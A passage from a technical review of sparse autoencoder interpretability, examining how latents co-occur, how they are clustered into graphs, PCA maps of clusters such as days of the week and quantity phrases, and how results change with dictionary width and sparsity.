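Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight of an edge, $k_i$ is the total weight of latent $i$'s edges, $W$ is the total weight of all edges, and $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ are in the same community and 0 otherwise. The formula's value increases as the weight of edges inside communities exceeds what random placement would give by a larger amount. A higher resolution $\gamma$ leads to smaller communities.

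For the seven latents, with $\gamma = 1$ and no threshold, the best division is ABC and DEFG, with a modularity of 0.39. Putting all seven in one community gives a modularity of 0. If the weight between C and D rises to 0.22, the best division stays the same, whereas the threshold search would have isolated F. The drawback is that G joins a community because of one very weak edge.

Modularity has its own problem with small clusters in large graphs. Merging two communities $a$ and $b$ raises $Q$ whenever the total weight between them exceeds

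$$\gamma\,\frac{k_a k_b}{2W}.$$

If two communities each have a total weight of 2 and $2W$ is 10,000, an edge of only 0.0005 between them is enough to merge them when $\gamma = 1$. Clusters of five to eight latents in a wide dictionary could easily be merged into larger communities, so researchers should try several values of $\gamma$. In the study of musical artists, which varied $\gamma$ from 0.3 to 5, the main communities were stable between 0.5 and 1.5. The study used Leiden because Louvain can produce communities that are poorly connected internally.

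Winnicki and colleagues built graphs from Gemma Scope SAEs with about 65,000 latents each, using Jaccard weights and keeping only each latent's strongest neighbors rather than applying a single global threshold. This preserves edges in parts of the graph where all the weights are low. However, if every latent keeps its strongest neighbors, even an independent latent gets some edges.

To reduce the number of generic hubs, they first removed latents that weren't specific to biology, using history and geology textbooks for comparison. The resulting graph placed material from the same chapter of the biology textbook close together. This is encouraging, but the filtering had already considered whether latents were concentrated in particular chapters, so the chapters weren't a fully independent test.

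Spectral clustering, which Li and colleagues used to find their "lobes", and k-means clustering both assign every latent to a group, and the researcher chooses the number of groups in advance. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used k-means to study the data that teaches language models which of two responses is better. They took latents that appeared in at least 200 examples and standardized each latent's activations across 30,000 sampled examples. They then compressed these into 128 numbers per latent, so that latents with correlated activations lay close together, and ran k-means on the result. This is practical for summarizing a dataset, but it can't show how many latents belong to no cluster, because it assigns every latent to one. The clusters also depend on how strongly latents activate, as well as on whether they fire together.

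### The effective rank of the co-activation matrix

A researcher can also summarize the whole matrix without dividing it into clusters. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) does this with the effective rank of $Z^\top Z$, where $Z$ has one row per input and one column per latent. If $\tilde\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of this matrix, rescaled to add up to 1, then

$$\operatorname{Erank}(Z^\top Z) = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{m} \tilde\lambda_i \log \tilde\lambda_i\Big).$$

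The sum is the entropy of the eigenvalues, so the effective rank is roughly the number of separate patterns of joint activity. It ranges from 1 to the width $m$. With on/off codes, $Z^\top Z$ is the matrix of joint counts. If two latents each fire 100 times and fire together $c$ times, the eigenvalues are $100 + c$ and $100 - c$. The effective rank is 2 if the latents never fire together, about 1.75 if they share 50 firings, and 1 if they always fire together.

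Unequal firing rates also lower the effective rank. Suppose 1,000 latents never fire together, and 100 of them fire 100 times as often as the rest. The effective rank is then about 159 rather than 1,000. Activation strengths also matter if $Z$ contains raw activations, since doubling a latent's strength quadruples its diagonal entry. Using the matrix of phi coefficients removes both problems. Its diagonal entries are all 1, and with enough text, independent latents have an effective rank close to $m$ whatever their firing rates. A shuffled table then shows how much of any remaining shortfall comes from sampling noise.

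*From Flat to Hierarchical* compares standard SAEs with one whose encoder picks latents one at a time, subtracting each from the activation vector before choosing the next. In vision models, this sequential SAE's effective rank rose steadily as more latents were allowed to be active, while the effective rank of standard SAEs soon levelled off. In preliminary tests on a small language model trained on children's stories, the sequential SAE's effective rank rose and then fell. A ReLU SAE's declined and levelled off, while a TopK SAE's dropped sharply once it used more latents than in training. The paper attributes falling rank to the SAE reusing the same latents. That may be right, but the effective rank of raw codes would also fall if a few latents became more frequent or stronger, even if the associations between latents stayed the same.

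### Checking whether clusters are real

One check is to split the documents at random into two halves, run the whole procedure on each, and compare the clusters. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) measures agreement between two sets of clusters by looking at which pairs of latents end up together:

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{\text{shared} - \text{expected}}{\text{average} - \text{expected}}.$$

"Shared" is the number of pairs clustered together in both halves, "expected" is the number chance would give, and "average" is the number clustered together in one half, averaged over the two halves. The index is 1 for identical clusters and about 0 for chance agreement.

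Suppose one half gives clusters ABC and DEF and an isolated latent G. If the only difference in the other half is that F is also isolated, the index is 0.74. If a slightly stronger edge between C and D merges the two clusters instead, the index is 0.28. Each isolated latent should count as its own cluster. Putting them all in one group would make the agreement look much better than it is, since most latents would be in that group in both halves.

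Louvain and Leiden also make random choices, so they can give different communities on the same graph. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025), which studied a network of model components, ran Louvain 100 times and recorded how often each pair landed in the same community. For latents, pairs grouped together in nearly every run are safer to interpret than pairs grouped together in half of them. But these runs all use the same co-occurrence counts, so they can't replace the split by document.

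Sweeping the threshold shows which clusters depend on its exact value. In the seven-latent example, ABC remains a separate cluster as the threshold rises from 0.15 to 0.30, but DEF loses F at 0.20. For a real SAE, the sweep could also vary the size limit (such as 50, 100, 200 and 400) and the activation cutoff. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles, 2026) reports a similar test on a different kind of graph, where each latent has its own network of the tokens that appear near its strong activations. The resulting clusters of latents were stable across 12 combinations of settings, as measured by the ARI and a similar index.

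Stable clusters can still result from firing rates alone, so the same procedure should also run on shuffled data. Even there, the threshold search will lower the threshold until the largest component approaches 200 latents, so large clusters in the real data are not evidence of more than chance. The comparison should therefore apply the threshold from the real data to the shuffled table. If 3,000 latents are in clusters in the real data and 30 are in the shuffled data, chance accounts for about 1 per cent of them. If 2,000 are in clusters in the shuffled data, the totals that the shuffle preserved are enough to explain most of the clustering.

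The result depends on what the shuffle keeps. *Heterogeneous Interaction Network Analysis (HINA)* (2026) ran a clustering algorithm on 200 shuffled versions of a network of students and their learning activities. Under the weaker of its two baselines, the algorithm found at least two clusters in every shuffle, because differences in students' activity levels were enough to separate them. Latents with very different firing rates could produce clusters in the same way, which is another reason to keep those rates fixed when shuffling. If a cluster still appears after shuffling within documents, a shared subject may be enough to explain it.

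## Reading a cluster as a small interpretable subspace

A cluster shows which latents tend to fire together, but not what their combinations mean. To find out, Clarke and colleagues looked at how strongly each latent in a cluster fires on each token. A cluster of five latents gives five numbers per token, so each token is a point in a five-dimensional space. A plot of these points can show whether tokens with similar meanings lie close together.

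### From activations to a map

The procedure starts with a finished cluster:

1. Search the text for tokens that activate latents in the cluster.
2. For each of these tokens, list the activations of the cluster's latents and ignore all other latents.
3. Apply principal component analysis (PCA). This finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most after that, and so on.
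4. Plot the tokens along two of these directions. Color them by the most active latent, by the combination of active latents or by the wording of the text.
5. Read the texts in each region of the plot and give the region a label.

The first component often measures little more than how strongly the whole cluster is active, so the second and third can be more informative.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, add a step before the PCA. They run the cluster's activations through the decoder, which gives the part of the activation vector that the cluster $C$ reconstructs:

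$$\hat{y}_C = \sum_{i \in C} z_i\, d_i.$$

The distance between two tokens, with activations $z$ and $z'$, then depends on the angles between the decoder directions:

$$\|\hat{y}_C - \hat{y}'_C\|^2 = \sum_{i,j \in C} (z_i - z'_i)(z_j - z'_j)\; d_i \cdot d_j.$$

Suppose two latents have directions of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.9, and each fires alone, with strength 1, on a different token. The two tokens are 1.41 apart in the raw activations but only 0.45 apart after decoding. A map of raw activations can therefore exaggerate the differences between nearly identical vectors. It matches a map of the decoded vectors if the directions are all perpendicular and equally long.

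### Quantities in Gemma 2 2B

The main example is a cluster in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B that fires on the word "of" in phrases about amounts. Latent 12257 is the hub and fires on all of the cluster's tokens. Three spokes fire on some of them, alone or together:

| Active latents, besides the hub | Typical phrase |
|---|---|
| none | "one of" |
| 5004 | "one of" a stated number, as in "one of five members" |
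| 15441 | "some of" |
| 12649 | "all of" |
| 5004 and 12649 | "both of", "each of" |
| 15441 and 12649 | "most of" |

One could guess what the combinations mean from the separate latents. Someone who looked only at the hub's strongest examples would label it "one of" and miss that it also fires on the other phrases.

The strengths carry information too. We can summarize the balance between the "some of" and "all of" latents with the ratio

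$$r = \frac{z_{12649}}{z_{15441} + z_{12649}}.$$

The phrase tends to be "many of" when $r$ is below one half and "almost all of" when it is above. Clarke and colleagues based this on mean activations for each phrase, so the result doesn't show how reliably $r$ would identify the phrase on a single token.

Clarke and colleagues labeled the phrases with fairly rough text-matching rules. The rules match a phrase anywhere in the surrounding snippet, so an unrelated "some of" earlier in the sentence can decide the label. They also assign "one of" to the stated-number group if the snippet contains any word from a list that includes "first" and "these". These errors should mostly blur the groups, so they are unlikely to have produced the match between labels and activations. But they make it hard to judge how cleanly the latents separate "one of" from "one of five", the distinction the researchers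 found least clear.

### Days of the week and positions in a link

The cluster for days of the week comes from layer 0 of GPT-2 Small, close to the model's input. It has one latent for each day, plus its hub. GPT-2 has different tokens for a word with and without a leading space, such as " Friday" and "Friday". Only the day's latent is active on a token with the space, while the day's latent and the hub are about equally active on a token without the space, so the eight latents can describe 14 kinds of token.

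The hub's role is hard to guess from its own examples. It fires most strongly on "Tuesday", so it looks like a second latent for that day. Clarke and colleagues found the same arrangement for the months of the year. Other layer 0 clusters have hubs that distinguish "-ise" from "-ize", "-ist" from "-ism", and "German" from "Germans".

On the second and third components, the days form several concentric rings in calendar order. The middle ring contains tokens without a leading space, while the outer and inner rings contain tokens with one. The innermost may also include abbreviations such as " Mon", on which the day latents fire more weakly.

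The PCA uses only activations, so decoder directions can't have affected the plot, although Clarke and colleagues take the ring as a sign that each latent's direction encodes how its day relates to the others. The order of the days could come from weak overlaps, if each day's latent also fires slightly on the neighboring days. The covariances would then repeat around the week, and the leading components would be a sine wave and a cosine wave, which place the days on a circle in order. If the day latents never overlapped, the activations wouldn't favor any particular order. Only one of the 360 possible circular orders matches the calendar, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Measuring the overlaps directly would show whether they explain the order.

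A cluster of five latents in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small tracks positions in web links. It fires mainly on one- and two-character tokens in the random-looking strings at the end of social media links. The PCA separates single-character tokens by their distance from the start of the string. Most of the latents respond to different sections of the string, while one responds mainly to lower-case letters.

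Clarke and colleagues examined positions from 0 to 10. If four latents each marked one section of that range, they could distinguish only four groups of positions, so any finer distinction would have to come from overlaps between the latents or from their relative strengths. The researchers suggest testing this by training a classifier to predict the exact position from the latents and comparing it with one that uses the model's full activations.

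### "How" and the possessive apostrophe

Clarke and colleagues attribute some other clusters to ambiguity. In layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, five latents fire on the word "how". One corner of the PCA plot contains uses that express degree ("how difficult this issue is"), another contains manner ("how doctors can ethically…"), and a third contains questions ("How did you guys meet?"). Several latents are active at once in the areas between the corners, and one of these areas contains the phrase "how I train you", which could belong to a question or a statement. Clarke and colleagues suggest that this overlap may reflect the model's uncertainty about the meaning.

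The published examples suggest a somewhat different reading. The manner corner includes "conclusions about how much wetland methane emissions", which expresses degree, and the question corner includes "How bad is" and "How important are", which also ask about degree. GPT-2 reads from left to right, so at the word "how" the latents can respond only to what came before, such as a preposition, the word "just" or the start of a sentence. They may therefore track what kind of continuation is likely, which fits the idea of uncertainty but not the grammatical labels.

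The model's next-word predictions provide a test of this reading. When the degree and manner latents are both active, the model should give substantial probability both to words like "much" and to words that begin a clause, such as "we".

A cluster in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B fires on possessive apostrophes, or on the "s" after them. Clarke and colleagues label its three corners as inanimate possessors ("the lattice's threshold"), named people or groups ("Fisher's exact test") and generic people ("the sellers' promise"). From one corner to another, one latent's activation falls roughly linearly while the other's rises.

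Spelling could explain part of this pattern. All eight published examples from the generic corner have a bare apostrophe after a word ending in "s", though two of them are names, "Majors" and "Jones". All eight from the named corner have an apostrophe followed by "s", though they include the generic "Buyer's Premium" and "Owner's Manuals". The difference between the two corners may depend on which token the cluster fired on. Spelling wouldn't explain the gradual change between them. Comparing named and generic possessors with the same spelling would show how much of the difference remains.

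### Circles that don't need joint firing

Engels and colleagues found circles in calendar order before Clarke and colleagues did, but they grouped latents by the similarity of their decoder directions, not by co-occurrence. The decoded clusters showed circles for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century in layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, and for days and months in Mistral 7B. Including the first component, which is overall strength, turns each circle into a cone.

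"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" defines when several dimensions belong to a single feature. It calls a multidimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude could be an example of independent parts, and separate directions for each breed of dog could be an example of parts that are never active together. A feature that can't be split in either way is irreducible.

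Real data rarely meet these conditions exactly, so they measured how close each cluster comes to meeting them:

- The separability index is the smallest mutual information between two perpendicular axes over all rotations. It is near zero if the feature splits into independent parts.
- The mixture index is the largest share of points that fall into a narrow band around zero along any single line, after a shift. It is high if one part is usually inactive.

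An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index. Among 1,000 clusters in GPT-2, the clusters for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a score that combined the two. On a score that combined them differently, months fell to 105th, while days and years both ranked in the top 12.

If exactly one latent fires for each day, the seven days are equally far apart in the raw activations, and the feature is reducible. After decoding, the same activations can form a heptagon in a plane, because the decoder directions for Monday and Tuesday are more similar than those for Monday and Thursday. A circle in the decoded vectors therefore doesn't require any two day latents to fire together. Sparse training encourages this arrangement, because representing each point on the circle with one latent is sparser than using two.

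Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circles. They gave models 49 problems such as "Two days from Monday is", one for each combination of day and number. Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. In these two models, they then moved the representation of the starting day to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the vector with its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector.

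In layer 8 of Mistral, they repeated the test with the plane found by the SAE. They measured the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the new one, so a more negative number means a stronger shift to the new answer. The SAE plane gave −2.01, compared with −2.58 for a circle fitted directly to that layer. In layer 6, the same SAE plane gave −2.32, while the circle fitted in layer 8 had almost no effect.

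GPT-2 has the same kind of circle but solved only 8 of the 49 problems, about as many as it would by guessing. A clear circle in a plot is therefore weak evidence that the model computes with it. Clarke and colleagues didn't run interventions on their clusters, so we don't know whether the distinctions in the plots of their clusters affect the model's output.

### Concept manifolds

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, extend the question to curved shapes in general. A concept manifold is a curve or surface in activation space along which a concept such as temperature, color or age varies smoothly. They found several in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. Moving an activation along the temperature curve gradually changed how the model described the weather, so the curve matters for the model's behavior. They distinguish three ways in which an SAE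 can represent a manifold:

| Arrangement | What the latents do | How they co-occur |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | A few latents span the whole manifold | They fire together |
| Shattering | Each latent covers its own region | They exclude one another |
| Dilution | Many partly redundant latents cover overlapping regions | Some pairs attract and others repel |

In a synthetic test with 48 known manifolds, four of them active in each sample, the SAE captured manifolds best when it used about four latents per sample. When it used fewer, unrelated manifolds shared latents, and when it used more, the manifolds became diluted. The Llama SAEs, which covered five designs, mostly diluted manifolds. Reconstructing a manifold well took many more latents than the manifold has dimensions.

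Most of the SAEs had some latents that fired on years with a particular last digit and others that carried information about the decade. Ten latents for the digit and 20 for the decade would be enough to identify any of 200 years. These latents combine two separate properties of one thing, as the day latents and their hub do in GPT-2.

A Jaccard graph can't find shattered manifolds, because latents that exclude one another have a similarity of zero. Bhalla and colleagues therefore use an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets. It sets $s_i = 1$ for an active latent and $s_i = -1$ for an inactive one, and assumes that

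$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big).$$

The term $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ fires. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures the link between two latents after accounting for all the others, and it can be positive or negative. Clustering by the absolute value of $J_{ij}$ groups latents that exclude one another as well as latents that fire together. Applied to an SAE for Llama, this method recovered the manifolds for temperature, color and political bias, and found a new one for uncertainty and measurement error in scientific texts.

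Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures for grouping latents by manifold. Ising couplings and conditional probabilities grouped them most clearly, while decoder similarity and the correlation of activation strengths failed. But the comparison used only nine latents, three for each of three manifolds the researchers had already identified. They also call this kind of grouping after training unreliable, because many latents respond to more than one thing.

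They also compared ways of plotting the latents for days and colors. Projecting the model's full activations onto the subspace spanned by the latents' decoder directions gave the most faithful plots. Using raw latent activations as coordinates was less faithful. Both plots would be worth making for clusters like those of Clarke and colleagues, because a shape that appears only in the raw latent activations may reflect how the SAE divides up the tokens.

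### Corners that appear by construction

A PCA plot of SAE activations often has corners that can be labeled, even when the latents are unrelated. Suppose three independent latents each fire on 1 per cent of tokens, with similar strengths. On 99 per cent of the tokens where any of them fires, only one does. Because activations can't be negative, these tokens lie along three rays from the origin. In a plot of the first two principal components, the rays are 120 degrees apart, with the strongest activations at the tips. Each corner therefore has a clear meaning if its latent does.

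Corners are therefore no evidence that a cluster forms a meaningful space. The areas between them matter more, because two or more latents are active there. In the quantity cluster, these areas contain intermediate phrases such as "most of", which couldn't be predicted from the corners alone.

Clarke and colleagues chose their Gemma examples by looking through the PCA plots of clusters with five to seven latents for ones they could interpret. These examples show that interpretable clusters exist, but not how common they are or how often random groups of latents would look equally meaningful. The Gemma clusters were generally harder to interpret than those in GPT-2. In Gemma, the most active latents on a cluster's tokens were also more often outside the cluster, so the plots may leave out much of what the SAE encodes on those tokens.

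Another limit is that the subspace of the number-word cluster covers only part of what the model represents about numbers. The strengths of two latents in the cluster follow the size of the number from "two" upwards, but the cluster lacks "one" and doesn't respond to digits. The word "one" may be missing because of absorption, in which a specific latent takes over part of a general latent's role.

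Unequal word frequencies can also make a latent look more specific than it is. In a cluster for ordinal words in layer 21 of Gemma 2 2B, three latents all had their strongest examples on "first". Clarke and colleagues then wrote prompts with equal numbers of each ordinal up to "tenth". On these prompts, only one of the three fired most strongly on "first", and the other two fired about equally on all the ordinals.

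Examining a cluster often reveals little more than examining its latents separately. Each day latent fires only on tokens for its own day, and the latents for "some of" and "all of" have clear meanings on their own. In the "how" plot, the two latents in the manner corner fire only in that corner. In these examples, the cluster helps mainly with interpreting hubs and latents whose strongest examples suggest a misleading label.

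### Joint prediction and random groups

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether groups of latents carry information that no single latent does. Levinson formed the groups by clustering the decoder directions of an SAE for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, then fitted a simplex (a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent) to the vectors each group reconstructs. The fit gives each token a set of weights that describe it as a mixture of the simplex's corners.

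If the model encodes mixtures, these weights should predict the next token better than the group's best single latent. If each latent just covers its own part of the space, which Levinson calls a tiling artifact, the best latent should predict about as well as the weights. Levinson fitted linear models to the probabilities of 50 tokens and scored them on held-out samples. He ran the test separately for samples near the corners and samples in the interior.

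Five of the 13 selected groups passed at least one version. Three random groups went through the same validation, and none passed according to the text and the listed p-values, although a table caption refers to one that passed in the interior. Even if all three failed, the comparison is weak, because if selected and random groups were equally likely to pass, all five passes would fall among the 13 selected groups about 29 per cent of the time. The random groups were also generally larger, with 17 to 51 latents compared with 4 to 26 in the selected groups.

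The joint model also had an advantage because a triangle provides two independent numbers per token, compared with one for a single latent. Comparing the joint model with the best pair of latents would show whether the simplex itself adds anything.

Levinson also pushed the model's activations towards particular corners and checked whether the generated text matched the corner's label. The eight real groups tested scored between 0.118 and 0.419, and random groups between 0.150 and 0.358. Without the random groups for comparison, all eight real groups would have seemed to support the interpretation.

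### Separating composition, ambiguity and artifact

The word "composition" covers two patterns in these clusters. In the cluster for days, two latents describe properties that the token has at the same time, naming Friday and having no leading space. In the quantity cluster, "most of" means something between "some of" and "all of", rather than both at once. The latents for "how" also trade off between corners. The activations therefore look much the same whether Clarke and colleagues call a cluster compositional or ambiguous, and the distinction depends on how a person reads the text.

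Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested the first kind of composition. If latents describe separate properties, adding "yellow" to "shovel" should add latents for yellow without removing those for shovel. In a synthetic setting with known features, wide SAEs came close to this. For real models, the researchers wrote 200 sequences that added up to five adjectives to a noun, and measured the share of the noun's latents that disappeared:

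$$R^{(k)} = \frac{|S_0 \setminus S_k|}{|S_0|}.$$

Here $S_0$ is the set of latents active on the noun alone, and $S_k$ is the set active on the same noun after $k$ adjectives. They found substantial losses and concluded that SAE latents don't add up in this way. The losses could also come from the model itself, which may represent a yellow shovel differently from a shovel. A TopK SAE can't pass the test in any case, because a new latent can become active only if another drops out.

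The same approach would work for clusters. In the days-of-the-week cluster, a researcher could use six days to measure how the hub latent's activation changes when the leading space is missing, then predict the change for the seventh. In the quantity cluster, they could compare how well the best single latent, the set of active latents, and the latents' activation strengths predict the phrase in new documents. If the strengths predicted it best, the finding about relative activation would hold for individual tokens as well as for averages.

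The same tests should run on groups of random latents with similar firing rates and strengths. The person or program that labels the regions shouldn't know which groups are real, and the labels should be scored on new text. This would show how often the procedure finds meaning by chance.

Another possibility is that the model has a separate direction for "most of" but the SAE has no latent for it, so the SAE approximates it with the two closest latents. Clarke and colleagues found that a sparser SAE for the same layer has a similar cluster with more distinct categories, so the amount of mixing depends at least partly on the SAE. To check for this without a second SAE, a researcher could average the model's activation vectors for "some of", "all of" and "most of" in otherwise matched sentences. The mixture reflects the model's own geometry if the average for "most of" lies between the other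 two, and a missing latent if it points in a separate direction.

The explanations lead to different predictions:

| Test | Composition | Ambiguity | SAE artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add earlier context that settles the meaning | The mixture remains | One latent takes over | The mixture remains |
| Compare average activation vectors | The mixed case follows from the separate ones | Mixed cases lie between the clear readings | The mixed case has a direction of its own |
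| Set both latents to their mixed-case strengths | The output fits the combined meaning | The output divides between the readings | The effect is weaker than with the model's own vector |

Interventions can also show whether two latents need a joint interpretation. The researcher changes latent $i$ alone, latent $j$ alone and then both, and measures how much each change affects the model's score for a chosen word. The interaction is

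$$I_{ij} = \Delta_{\text{both}} - \Delta_i - \Delta_j.$$

If $I_{ij}$ is close to zero for the words that matter, the two latents' effects add up, and each latent can have its own description even if the two often fire together. A large interaction means the effect of one latent depends on the other. Pairs from random groups are needed for comparison here too, because a language model's response to large changes isn't linear, so even unrelated latents can show some interaction.

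## Comparing dictionaries of different width and sparsity

If dependence between latents came only from dictionaries that are too small, a wider SAE would remove it. Clarke and colleagues found that co-occurrence and clusters both decline as width grows, and they suggested that finer latents fire more independently. However, several of their measurements would decline with width even if the dependence between latents stayed the same.

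### Results for seven widths

The main comparison used one SAE at each of seven widths for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. As the width rose from 768 to 49,152:

- the rate at which pairs fired together fell at every step;
- the mean number of active latents per token rose and then settled near 30, so an ever smaller fraction of the dictionary was active;
- the average cluster became smaller, most clearly when isolated latents were left out;
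- the share of latents in clusters fell and then levelled off.

Co-occurrence also fell with width in Gemma 2 2B, and SAEs with a lower L0 had smaller clusters.

The GPT-2 SAEs come from a set that Bloom published as *Feature Splitting for GPT2-Small*. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) lists the L0 of SAEs for the same layer and with the same widths. These are probably the same SAEs, because their training settings match a log in *Jbloom's workspace*. The listed L0 values are higher than 30, probably because Clarke and colleagues ignored activations below 1.5.

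| Width | L0, all non-zero activations | Average joint firings per pair if 30 latents fire on every token | Limit of 200 as share of dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 3,025 | 26% |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 756 | 13% |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 189 | 6.5% |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 47 | 3.3% |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 12 | 1.6% |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 2.9 | 0.8% |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 0.74 | 0.4% |

The third column is a calculation for 2.048 million tokens, the size of Clarke and colleagues' sample. The last column refers to the largest cluster that their threshold search allowed.

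### Why the average rate has to fall

A token with $K$ active latents contains $K(K-1)/2$ joint firings, and a dictionary of width $m$ has $m(m-1)/2$ pairs to share them. The average co-occurrence rate over all pairs is therefore

$$\overline{p_{ij}} = \frac{E[K(K-1)]}{m(m-1)}.$$

This holds however the latents depend on each other. If $K$ is always 30, the average rate falls about 4,100-fold between the narrowest and widest SAEs. Clarke and colleagues show the rates as box plots, which mark the median. The median has to fall too, because the median of quantities that can't be negative is at most twice their mean.

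The average co-occurrence rate can fall while dependence increases. Suppose a dictionary of 1,000 latents has an L0 of 30, and all the latents fire independently at the same rate. A second dictionary has 50,000 latents and the same L0, but its latents come in pairs that always fire together. The average co-occurrence rate is about 2,400 times lower in the second dictionary.

Comparing the average with its expected value doesn't help much. If the latents were independent, the average would be $(E[K]^2 - \sum_i p_i^2)/(m(m-1))$, so the width cancels out of the ratio:

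$$\frac{\text{average observed}}{\text{average expected}} = \frac{E[K(K-1)]}{E[K]^2 - \sum_i p_i^2}.$$

With 30 latents active on every token and equal firing rates, the ratio is 0.97 at both ends of the range. This ratio, like the covariance identity, depends only on the firing rates and on how much $K$ varies. Co-occurrence does fall steadily, but that is not evidence that latents become more independent.

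### Comparing the spread with the expected rates

The spread of the co-occurrence rates is more informative than their average. Clarke and colleagues found that some pairs of latents fired together more often than expected and others less often, but the pairs that did so more often became less common as dictionary width grew.

At the narrowest widths, sampling error is too small to explain large departures from independence. At width 768, two latents with average firing rates should fire together about 3,100 times by chance, which gives a sampling error of around 2 per cent if tokens are independent draws. Similarity between tokens within documents would increase the error, but not enough to explain large departures. Variation in the number of active latents could explain some of them.

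The trend with width is much less certain. At width 49,152, two average latents should fire together by chance less than once in the whole sample. At width 768, a sample of about 500 tokens would give the same expected count. To reach a p-value below 0.001, the pair in the narrow dictionary must fire together about 6 per cent more often than expected by chance, and the pair in the wide dictionary about eight times as often.

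The plots also leave out the many rare pairs that never fired together in wide SAEs, because they show joint counts on a logarithmic scale that starts at one. We can't tell from these distributions whether strong associations disappear in wide SAEs or most pairs are just too rare to measure.

### What the size limit does to clusters

The limit of 200 latents can by itself make clusters look smaller in wider dictionaries. Suppose that at every width, one cluster contains 200 latents and another 8 per cent of the dictionary forms clusters of two:

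| Width | Mean size of clusters | Mean size, counting isolated latents | Share of latents in clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 8.2 | 1.43 | 34% |
| 6,144 | 2.8 | 1.08 | 11% |
| 49,152 | 2.1 | 1.05 | 8.4% |

Average cluster size falls, and the share of latents in clusters falls and then levels off, as in the real data. But the share of latents in clusters of two stays the same. The example shows that the trend could arise without any general increase in independence, though it doesn't show that the limit caused the trend in the real data.

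Jaccard similarity can also fall because latents in wider SAEs more often fail to fire on texts where they should. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tested how reliably latents fire on texts similar to those that activate them. Average sensitivity in Gemma Scope was 0.92 to 0.94 at a width of 65,000 and 0.85 to 0.87 at a million, and the decline remained after controlling for firing frequency. As a rough illustration, if two latents should always fire together but miss texts independently, their Jaccard similarity would be 0.87 at a sensitivity of 0.93 and 0.75 at 0.86.

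The finding that lower L0 gives smaller clusters has a similar problem. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, SAEs with about 16,000 latents have mean L0s from 22 to 445. If $K$ didn't vary between tokens, the average co-occurrence rate would be about 430 times higher at the top of that range than at the bottom, and the Jaccard similarity expected by chance would be about 20 times higher. The threshold search partly adjusts for this, but clusters at different L0s are then formed using different thresholds.

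The quantity cluster is more direct evidence that sparsity matters, since it had more distinct categories at an L0 of 22 than at about 80. But this is only one cluster, and Clarke and colleagues leave a systematic test to future work.

They also counted how many clusters were active on each token, treating a cluster as active if any of its latents fired. In Gemma, this number stayed close to the number of active latents as L0 changed. For example, if 30 active latents belong to 29 clusters, counting isolated latents as clusters of one, only one of the 435 active pairs shares a cluster. Most joint firings therefore seem to happen between latents in different clusters. This suggests that clusters account for little of the activity on a typical token, but it doesn't show that latents in different clusters fire independently.

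### Finer latents and combined latents

Clarke and colleagues suggest that a small SAE might have separate latents for "red" and "circle", while a larger one could have a latent for "red circle". Leask and colleagues illustrate the same idea with three colors and three shapes. A small SAE can represent all nine combinations with six latents, two of which fire each time. A larger SAE with nine latents can give each combination its own latent, so only one needs to fire. Training for sparsity therefore favors combined latents, even if the model represents color and shape separately.

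But this change doesn't make the latents independent. Suppose 9,000 of 900,000 tokens refer to a colored shape, with all nine combinations equally common:

| Dictionary | Pairs | Observed joint firings | Expected joint firings | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six latents | 9 pairs of a color and a shape | 1,000 each | 10 | 100 |
| | 6 pairs of two colors or two shapes | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Nine latents | all 36 pairs | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |

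The positive associations are gone in the larger dictionary. No two of its latents ever fire together, so a Jaccard graph would show nine isolated latents. However, the expected count for each pair is only 1.1, and independent latents would produce a count of zero a third of the time, so the latents look close to independent.

There is some evidence that combined latents exist. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. The second SAE described each direction as a mixture of about four "meta-latents" from a dictionary of 2,304. The direction for Albert Einstein, for example, included components for science, famous people, Germany and words starting with "E". Given descriptions of a latent's components, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time. But the mixtures explained only 55 per cent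 of the variance in the directions, and they don't show that separate latents for the components fired together in a smaller SAE.

A toy model in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) predicts that when concepts occur together often enough, the best SAE under a sparsity constraint bundles them into one latent. The model allows only all-or-nothing combinations of concepts, so it explains why bundling could happen but doesn't show how common it is in real SAEs.

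A simulation by Bolik and colleagues suggests the opposite. They generated activations with 1,000 coordinates from up to 5,000 features, each active with probability 0.2, and trained SAEs with widths from 50 to 10,000. Wider SAEs were better at representing a pair of features with the same latents that represented each feature alone. They improved even while they had fewer latents than there were features. But the features were independent and very often active, so the simulation doesn't show what happens when red and circle are rare and tend to occur together.

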